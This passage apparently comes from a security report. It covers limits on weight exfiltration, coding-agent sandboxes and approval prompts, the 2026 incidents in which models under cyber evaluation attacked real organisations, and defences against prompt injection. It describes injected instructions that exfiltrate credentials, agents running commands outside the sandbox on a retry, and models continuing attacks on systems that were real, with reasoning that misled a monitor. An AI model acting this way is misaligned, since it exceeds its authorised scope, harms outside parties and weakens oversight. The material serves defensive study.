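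These allowances add up, however. A thief who controls all 3,000 servers can send 6 terabytes a day, so R in the formula has to include every route the thief controls. Per-machine limits contain a partial break-in, but to contain a complete one the developer also needs a limit at the boundary that all the traffic crosses, and a separate boundary around each copy of the weights.

The developer can also set a separate limit for each channel. Answers to users need a lot of capacity, but administrators' commands and error reports need very little, so those channels can have low limits that should make them almost useless for stealing weights.

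The limit must also sit outside the machines it restricts. If a server counts its own traffic, whoever takes over the server can change the count. Redwood Research suggests cables that cannot physically carry data faster than the limit, along with several independent devices that measure what passes through them.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for resisting the most capable state attackers, includes a similar limit. The weights would stay in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside one building, and hardware at its boundary would cap the outgoing rate. The cap would work "even if attempts go undetected". Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted physical media, which might rule out training one model across several sites. According to the draft, this approach requires the model to be much larger than the outputs that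 need to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes further and proposes data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. RAND thinks the design can be built with proven technology, but recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects because its limited connectivity and fixed software make it unsuitable for most other uses.

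### What AI companies have in place

Anthropic introduced egress limits in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls and calls the egress limits "preliminary" and experimental. The limits had already forced Anthropic to work out how data left its systems, which made suspicious transfers easier to find.

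These limits were only partly structural. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use, so a thief who stays within the normal range may avoid the block. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to finish before being caught. It gave no figure for the permitted transfer rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

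Anthropic also announced two-party authorisation for access to the weights at the same time. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. These requirements make it less likely that one stolen account will expose the weights.

ASL-3 aims to stop theft of the weights by criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Two-party authorisation makes theft harder for these insiders, but Anthropic doesn't claim that ASL-3 as a whole would prevent it.

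In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic said in 2026 that ASL-3 protections covered its most powerful models and that it would maintain or improve them, but that it could not promise a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In 2025 the company had described egress limits as a step towards moving the weights to isolated networks, if that became necessary. By May 2026 it doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years.

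The roadmap also lists research on "provable inference". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a related method, which estimates how likely it is that the stated model produced each token of an answer without tampering. This limits how much stolen data a thief could hide in ordinary answers, so the amount stolen this way could be much smaller than the total amount of data allowed out.

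Some of the weights are held outside Anthropic's own buildings. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists models available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. ASL-3 requires such partners to have equivalent security controls, so the protection also depends on how well each partner applies them.

Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing to the SL5 draft, which describes the fifth of RAND's five security levels. They say the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement, and it is not evidence that either company has installed such a limit. The speaker in an undated talk, *Security*, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing the second level and moving to the third, which is meant to stop more advanced criminal groups and insiders.

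### Approvals and exceptions

Hardware can enforce a rate limit without relying on human judgment, but people choose the limit and can raise it. They will sometimes have good reasons to, such as moving a new model to another data centre before a launch. If an engineer raises the limit for the move and forgets to lower it again, the protection is gone and nothing appears to be wrong. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among the work still to do. A developer could require two people to approve any increase, or design the hardware so that changing the limit requires replacing a piece of equipment.

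Two-party authorisation also combines automatic enforcement with human judgment. The software can refuse access until a second person agrees, whether or not anyone is suspicious. But that person must judge whether the stated reason is genuine, and a dishonest colleague will give one that sounds routine. Frequent requests are likely to cause approval fatigue, so the control works best where few people need access to the weights.

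The two controls address different kinds of theft. An attacker who has taken over a server that already uses the weights doesn't need to ask anyone for access, but still has to get the data past the egress limit. An employee with approved access might avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a storage device, so the developer also needs searches and guards at the building.

### Copying a model through its answers

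An egress limit does not stop a competitor from training another model on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. The limit is designed to let answers through, and a billion tokens of text take up about 4.5 gigabytes, less than half of one day's allowance in the first example. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals, so distillation is less useful to a competitor than stealing the weights, but it doesn't require breaking into anything.

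Distillation, in which customers collect a model's answers to train another model, is already happening on a large scale. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) includes a case that the company called "an industrial-scale, covert campaign", according to the US broadcaster WDBO. It was the only case in the report that involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models. To stop distillation, a developer has to judge which customers are collecting answers for training. Better compression may even help those customers, because it lets them fit more useful information into each bit they receive.

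The methods used to build a model are even harder to protect by limiting how fast data can leave. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of these methods can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

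## Coding agents: from approval prompts to operating-system sandboxes

Coding agents, AI models that write, run and test software, often work on a developer's own computer, where they can delete files or send out secrets such as the access key for a company's cloud account. Limiting the volume of outgoing data does not protect an access key, which fits on one line, but a sandbox can restrict where data goes. Anthropic added a sandbox to its coding agent, Claude Code, after its first safeguard, asking the user for approval, proved unreliable.

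### Asking before each action

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a shell command (a typed instruction that starts a program) or using the network. Anthropic thought this could work because most users were developers, who can usually tell what a command will do.

Approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

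These figures suggest that review had become a formality, but they don't prove it. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests, which is more than the real users did. An approval rate also doesn't show whether the few requests users refused were the dangerous ones.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests. This is some evidence that they read individual requests less carefully, although plans may also give them more to disagree with.

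A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who catches it. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

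The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers at work probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated reviewer. But developers who caught five times as many dangerous commands as the testers would still miss about a third.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem to take the same care when approving its actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but people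 have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and files and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, some of them to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

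By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with approval prompts switched off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, which can run any code.

### Two boundaries around each command

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced a sandbox that sets two boundaries around the agent's shell commands:

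- **Filesystem isolation.** A command can change files in the project's folder and a few other places, such as a folder for temporary files. It cannot change anything else on the computer.
- **Network isolation.** A command has no direct route to the network. Its connections pass through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks each destination against a list of permitted ones.

The operating system enforces the limits on both file and network access. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts the command with a restricted view of the computer's files and network. On macOS, a built-in feature called Seatbelt checks what the command tries to do against a set of rules. The restrictions also apply to every program that the command starts, so a script can't avoid them by launching another program. The model takes no part in these checks, so an attacker who completely deceives it still has to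 get past the operating system or a network proxy.

File and network restrictions are each weak without the other. If a command could use the network freely, it could read a secret and send it anywhere. If it could change any file, it could alter one that the computer later runs outside the sandbox, such as a script that runs whenever a terminal window opens. That script would have full network access.

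With both boundaries in place, Claude Code can run many commands without asking, because the damage they can do is limited. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The 84% figure measures the reduction in approval prompts, not how many attacks the sandbox stops. Turning the prompts off entirely would reduce them by 100% without providing any protection. The sandbox's security comes from its two boundaries, and the 84% is mainly evidence that developers can work within them.

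Fewer prompts may improve security indirectly. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous action, and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the dangerous share rises from 0.1% to about 0.6%. People generally find more targets when targets are less rare, and they would also be less tired. But this works only if the dangerous action still triggers a prompt. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a simulation of agents that make payments. A policy that required approval only for large amounts and new payees still let attacks succeed in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that needed no approval.

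### The same attack under each design

A developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. One of the project's files contains a planted instruction to send the developer's cloud access key to an unfamiliar server, and the agent follows it.

Under the first design, reading needs no approval, so the agent reads the file. It then asks to run a command that would read the key and send it. The developer sees that command, perhaps after dozens of routine ones, and is the only barrier. If the developer clicks "approve", the command sends the key within a second or so.

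With the sandbox on, the command can run without a prompt and, by default, read the key. It can't send the key directly, and the server is not on the proxy's list of allowed destinations. In manual mode, Claude Code then asks the user whether to allow the new destination. In auto mode, a second model called a classifier reviews it. An organisation can also set the proxy to refuse every unlisted destination without asking anyone, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*.

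Only the last setting is fully structural. The others leave a decision that someone can get wrong, but they improve on the first design because a strange server name is easier to judge than a long command.

There is a second way out. Some programs don't work inside the sandbox, so when a command fails there, the agent may try to run it again without the sandbox. The permission mode determines who decides, as Anthropic explains in its documentation:

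| Permission mode | Who decides on a retry outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user |
| Auto | The classifier |
| "Don't ask" | Nobody; Claude Code refuses |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody; the command runs |

A rule that a user wrote to avoid prompts can also approve a retry outside the sandbox. A developer who once allowed a common download tool, for instance, may have unknowingly let the agent run it outside the sandbox. Users can prevent this by switching off the retry.

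An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why a boundary can matter even when a person is paying attention. A researcher on an internal security team sent an employee a message that looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed routine steps with an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Neither the employee, who had just agreed to run the task, nor the model, which received the instructions from its own user, had reason to object. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections would have protected the credentials.

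### What the sandbox leaves open

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. It works on macOS and Linux, and on Windows only inside a Linux environment. If the sandbox can't start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without it. An organisation that relies on the sandbox can make Claude Code exit instead.

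Running commands unprotected when the sandbox fails violates the principle of fail-safe defaults. The list of permitted network destinations follows that principle because it starts empty, but the rules for reading files don't. By default, a sandboxed command can read most of the computer's files, including those that usually hold login credentials. Unless the user blocks access to them, only the network boundary protects those credentials.

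OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable sandbox. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes versions for macOS, Linux and Windows. Brethof AI, a small review site, tested Codex on Linux and found that it runs commands in a sandbox by default (*Codex CLI review*).

Claude Code's sandbox also covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, which are fixed checks on tool calls. Blocking a file in the sandbox doesn't stop the built-in reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of permitted destinations doesn't apply to the web tool. Connectors to other services also run outside the sandbox. In the example, the developer would have to restrict these tools separately to protect the key.

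Running all of Claude Code in a container (an isolated environment that shares the computer's operating system) or a virtual machine puts every tool inside one boundary. Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, whose users are often not programmers and can't be expected to judge a shell command. In the original version, no component had the authority to let a command run outside the virtual machine. Because any failure at start-up made the product unusable, Anthropic later moved the part that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, but kept the commands inside.

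Data can also leave through a permitted destination. Many developers need to allow the code-hosting site GitHub, but an attacker can have an account there too. The standard proxy checks the destination's name but does not look inside encrypted traffic. Because the program supplies that name, a malicious program may be able to disguise where its data is going. A company can install its own proxy to decrypt and inspect the traffic, but then it has more software to maintain and trust. Claude Cowork's filter failed in a similar way by allowing data to leave through an approved address.

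Some failures happen before the boundary is in place. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several flaws in Claude Code, three of which let a project's files run code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, before asking for consent. Anthropic fixed this by delaying that step until the user agrees. These three flaws were lapses in complete mediation, which has to cover start-up too.

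Finally, bubblewrap and Seatbelt depend on the operating system's kernel, so a flaw there can defeat even a perfectly configured sandbox. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) warned of one such flaw, which had gone unnoticed in most versions of Linux for nearly a decade. A virtual machine adds another barrier because it has its own kernel. Developers of frontier models also have to choose between these sandboxes and virtual machines when they build test environments.

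### Replacing the user with a classifier

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default, so the sandbox is not its main replacement for approval prompts. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code, a code editor. Auto mode is another measure that depends on judgment, since it uses a classifier to review riskier actions before they run and block those that seem destructive or that the user didn't authorise.

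Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new thing the agent needs to reach. A classifier is appealing because it works without that configuration.

The classifier also did much better than the testers in Anthropic's study, blocking 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding a human reviewer behind the classifier would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

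If misses were independent, a reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands would have about an even chance of missing at least one of six. Results were better in tests by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the attacks succeeded. But it had developed the attacks against an older model, and ten attempts at one scenario are not ten independent tests. If the scenarios are treated as 72 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 4%. Attackers who can adapt to the classifier may succeed more often than that.

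A sandbox and a classifier can work together. The classifier can stop an agent from deleting the wrong files inside the project, which the sandbox allows. If the classifier mislabels a harmful connection as harmless, the sandbox can still block it, provided that the classifier can't also approve exceptions to the sandbox. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, not as a substitute for it.

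### Approving actions and overseeing a system

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, has argued against relying on a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what an AI system does. He told The Register that "humans are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he argues that reviewers quickly lose attention when they make the same decision repeatedly. He instead proposes "accountability end to end", along with permissions and feedback that keep agents under control, according to The Executive Brief's *Amazon Security's Eric Brandwine says humans in the loop fail*.

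Others hold that people must stay in control of systems that can seriously harm someone. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The Act's high-risk category includes hiring systems and some medical devices, so an ordinary coding agent probably falls outside it, but approval prompts are supposed to serve the same principle.

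The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Brandwine objects to repeated approval, which Article 14 does not generally require. An exception is remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article also calls for overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is close to Brandwine's concern.

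Evidence from Claude Code suggests that approving actions one at a time is a poor way to oversee an agent that takes many of them. Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the overall direction of the work and step in when it goes wrong. The higher rejection rate for plans fits this pattern, since plans come up less often than commands and give users a better idea of what the agent is trying to do.

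Interruption still depends on someone noticing, and it comes too late to prevent some harms. A developer can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong part of a program and restore the old version, but can't recall an access key that has already left the computer. Structural measures are therefore most justified for actions that are quick, irreversible and never necessary for the agent's work, such as sending credentials to an unknown server.

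An agent's job may include irreversible actions, such as changing a company's live database, and no fixed boundary can tell a good change from a bad one. Human approval makes more sense for such actions, if the requests are rare and the prompt explains the effect. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to want a similar combination. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half of the responses called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

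A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but it can also make the agent harder to observe. When companies tested Claude Cowork, their security teams found that the software they use to monitor employees' computers couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine where the agent runs. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, which helps them investigate an incident but doesn't let them watch the agent live and stop it.

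## The 2026 incidents in which AI models reached the internet from test environments

Developers also use sandboxes when they test how well a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks. In a typical test, the model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers usually switch off the filters that block dangerous requests in the released product, so that they can measure the most the model can do. The sandbox may then be the main thing keeping the model's attacks away from other people's computers.

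In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations over the internet.

### Anthropic: an open connection that nobody had checked

On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported a review of 141,006 evaluation runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In four of the six, the models attacked the same organisation. The earliest run dated from April. All six involved test environments from the security company Irregular.

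Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction noting that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape".

Neither company knew about the connection until July. Anthropic began its review on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and had found the three incidents by 24 July. At first it could reach only two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

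The review also missed a fourth incident, from January. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found it among runs that its first search had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the incident, which brings the total to seven runs. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe.

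Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find something that happened in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Even then, the reviewer would have had to recognise what the transcript showed.

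Anthropic was relying on a network boundary that did not exist. This was hard to notice in ordinary use because a model that solved the exercise as intended did not need the open connection. Nobody complained about access left open by mistake, as one would expect from Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults.

### OpenAI: a flaw in the one service the models could reach

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The environment had no direct internet access, but the models could reach one internal service, which supplied software packages, and that service had a flaw nobody knew about.

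OpenAI had built its boundary and, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), had tested it. But the package service needed its own internet connection to download software. The models stayed offline only as long as the service handled every request correctly, so the service was part of the trusted base. It was a third-party product with another purpose, far from the small, fully analysed component that Anderson had in mind for a reference monitor.

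OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July after an outage, and according to the company's timeline, the models regained internet access on the day the rebuild was finished.

An internal OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to the outage did not know how significant it was. Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, on 19 July. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on much of its training and internal coding work, but not on these evaluations.

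### The UK AI Security Institute: internet access by choice

AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no evidence of real-world harm.

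According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten runs. AISI tested it in 43 runs, so its rate was about one run in five. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was one run in 35.

A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. There was no boundary, however, between the agents and the internet. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier, weaker models and, by its own account, did not reconsider it soon enough as models improved.

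AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. In the most serious case, a person outside the institute recognised malicious code and refused to accept it. AISI writes that the margin was narrow in several cases, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

### Why telling a model that it is offline is not a boundary

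A sentence in a prompt has no effect on the network. If a connection is open, the sentence prevents harm only when the model acts on it, so it is a judgment-dependent measure at best. Anthropic's statement that the model had "no internet access" was weaker still, because it described the environment without forbidding anything, and the prompts did not say which systems the model could attack. A model that believes such a statement has a reason to treat every real computer it finds as part of the simulation.

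Anthropic gave roughly this explanation for the incidents in July but withdrew it in September. The explanation had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, which Anthropic now thinks was biased towards conclusions that let the models carry on. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points within its transcript and made it clearer that the systems were real, its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

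Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real, but it continued in most re-runs. So even an accurate description of the environment would have been unreliable protection.

Anthropic now asks evaluators to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone misconfigures the network. But models don't always obey instructions. Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. At 30% per run, the chance of at least one such action in ten independent runs is 97%. The exercise was deliberately hard, so rates in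 ordinary evaluations are probably much lower.

OpenAI built a test based on its own incident and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. But developers run cyber evaluations many thousands of times. If such an improvement brought the failure rate down to one run in 10,000, 10,000 runs would still carry about a 63% chance of at least one failure.

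### What the three organisations changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. All three organisations have since announced both structural measures and measures that depend on judgment.

| Organisation | Structural measures | Measures that rely on noticing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No internet access by default; a configuration check before every evaluation; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | A classifier that blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person; wider review of transcripts |
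| OpenAI | More isolated sandboxes; network controls designed to hold even if one service is compromised | Compulsory monitoring of the reasoning of its more capable models; alerts that page staff |
| AISI | Detailed limits on network access; no internet access unless staff can justify it | Monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run |

A configuration check is structural if software refuses to start the run until the check passes, like the interlock on a factory drum. A check that only requires an engineer to confirm that the environment looks right still depends on the engineer's judgment, which can be wrong or rushed.

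An automatic check could use a program inside the sandbox to try every ordinary route to the outside, and cancel the run if any attempt succeeds. This would probably have found the open connection in Irregular's environment, but it would not have found the route in OpenAI's, which was open only to someone who had discovered the flaw.

Anthropic asks its partners to look for unknown flaws by having the model try to break out of the sandbox before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI is automating similar tests. These tests should find many weaknesses, but Anderson's objection to attack teams also applies to them.

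Removing a connection deals with both kinds of failure, because the model can't exploit flaws in a service it can't reach. A developer could copy the necessary software into the sandbox before the run and leave out the package service. This makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can download new tools from the internet as they go. AISI hopes that detailed limits will preserve some of that realism.

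Few test environments can work without any connections. Anthropic's rules allow one connection, to the interface through which the environment communicates with the model, and keep its access key outside the environment. That connection is now part of the trusted base, as OpenAI's package service was. OpenAI's response is to add more barriers, so that compromising a single service is not enough to give a model internet access.

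Anthropic and AISI also want evaluators to confirm that each exercise has a solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation involved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other while breaking the rules. Removing impossible tasks should reduce the number of dangerous attempts, but it doesn't strengthen the boundary.

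### The case for having both

Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But even good isolation needs monitoring, since OpenAI had isolation in place and its models still reached the internet. Structural measures tend to fail without alerting anyone, so a person or an automated system has to notice when models are getting through.

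Monitoring can't replace a containment boundary. Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents and found that the new ones, which block actions during a run, caught the behaviour reliably. But one type of monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Both companies ran these tests on incidents they already understood, so the monitors may do worse on new ones.

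Alerts also have to reach people who will act on them. OpenAI's early warnings in May did not reach the right people. At Anthropic, human reviewers dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of measure can work together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a sandbox has a flaw the model can find, and that a monitor independently misses 10% of harmful actions. The chance that a single harmful action gets past both is 0.5%. If the model makes 20 attempts and the monitor only blocks the ones it catches, the chance that at least one succeeds is

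0.05 × (1 − 0.9^20) ≈ 4.4%

which is hardly better than having no monitor. If the first alarm immediately stops every run, however, harm occurs only when the monitor misses the first attempt, and the chance stays at 0.5%.

The benefit therefore depends on how much activity an alarm stops, and how quickly. Anthropic's classifier ends the task at once. At OpenAI, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent can do a lot in that time, and OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown automatic in severe cases. A monitor would still have to detect the problem, but nobody would have to decide whether to act on it.

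### The European Commission's inquiry

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had said only that it had asked both companies for information and was assessing their replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act.

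The AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such failures. If it doesn't, developers may be free to decide whether to check a test environment's connections before each run.

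## Fixed rules that check an agent's tool calls

An AI agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this text to this address" that ordinary software carries out. Developers can often cut a test environment off from the internet, but an email assistant must be able to send email. Some systems therefore leave the tools in place and check every call against fixed rules outside the model. These rules are mainly meant to stop prompt injection.

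### Why models follow planted instructions

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of any email it opens as one long sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to respect the marks, which makes it more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues in which neither prompting nor further training reliably made models keep instructions and data apart.

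Databases had the same weakness until parameterized queries fixed it. Operating systems addressed a related attack in a similar way, by not running anything stored in memory set aside for data. Neither fix transfers directly to language models, because an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, whereas a database can store a customer's name without interpreting it.

### Defences that depend on recognising an attack

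*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences, most of which failed once attackers adapted. Two use prompts to remind the model which text to obey. They let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but more than 95% of adapted ones. For a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The paper also tested four detectors, separate models that screen text for attacks. Three failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71%.

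Many of the successful attack messages looked like ordinary office notes that presented the harmful step as part of the user's task. A detector that flagged them would also flag many genuine notes. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks.

Models themselves have become much harder to fool. The 63.0% success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 after 100 attempts came from very strong attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The table shows how often attackers succeeded against two newer models, and how often they would have succeeded over several attempts if the attempts were independent.

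| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Several, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3% |

Anthropic published these figures in July 2026 from a newer Gray Swan test, so they are not directly comparable with those for Opus 4.5.

In another test of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts succeeded. The successes were concentrated in 13 scenarios, whereas about 27 would have had at least one if all 40 had been equally vulnerable. When Anthropic added probes that inspect what tools return before the model acts on it, the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to 4.

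These tests probably understate what an attacker could achieve by adapting to Opus 5, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models. But real attackers rarely get 200 attempts at a system they can study freely.

Results also vary with the setting. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. Extra safeguards reduced this to 57.1%. For Opus 5 working in a browser, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The article also noted that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved.

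A model as robust as Opus 5 may be good enough for an assistant that only drafts replies. If the assistant can also make payments, one successful attack may be costly, and anyone who can send it email can keep trying.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses information-flow control instead of trying to recognise attacks. It gives every piece of data one label for trust and another for secrecy, and tracks both labels as the data moves.

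1. **Labelling.** When a tool returns data, software around the tool attaches the labels. The body of an email might be untrusted, with its sender and recipients as the permitted readers.
2. **Combining.** Anything made from several pieces of data takes the stricter label. It is trusted only if every piece is trusted, and only people who may read every piece may read it.
3. **Checking.** Before each tool call, ordinary software compares the labels with the rules and blocks the call if it breaks one.

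For two texts x and y, the secrecy label of a summary of both is

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read x, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read y, only Ben and Chloe may read the summary.

One basic rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if the agent chose it using trusted data alone. Another allows data to go only to its permitted readers. The second rule can't prevent a prompt injection by itself, but it limits what a successful one can leak.

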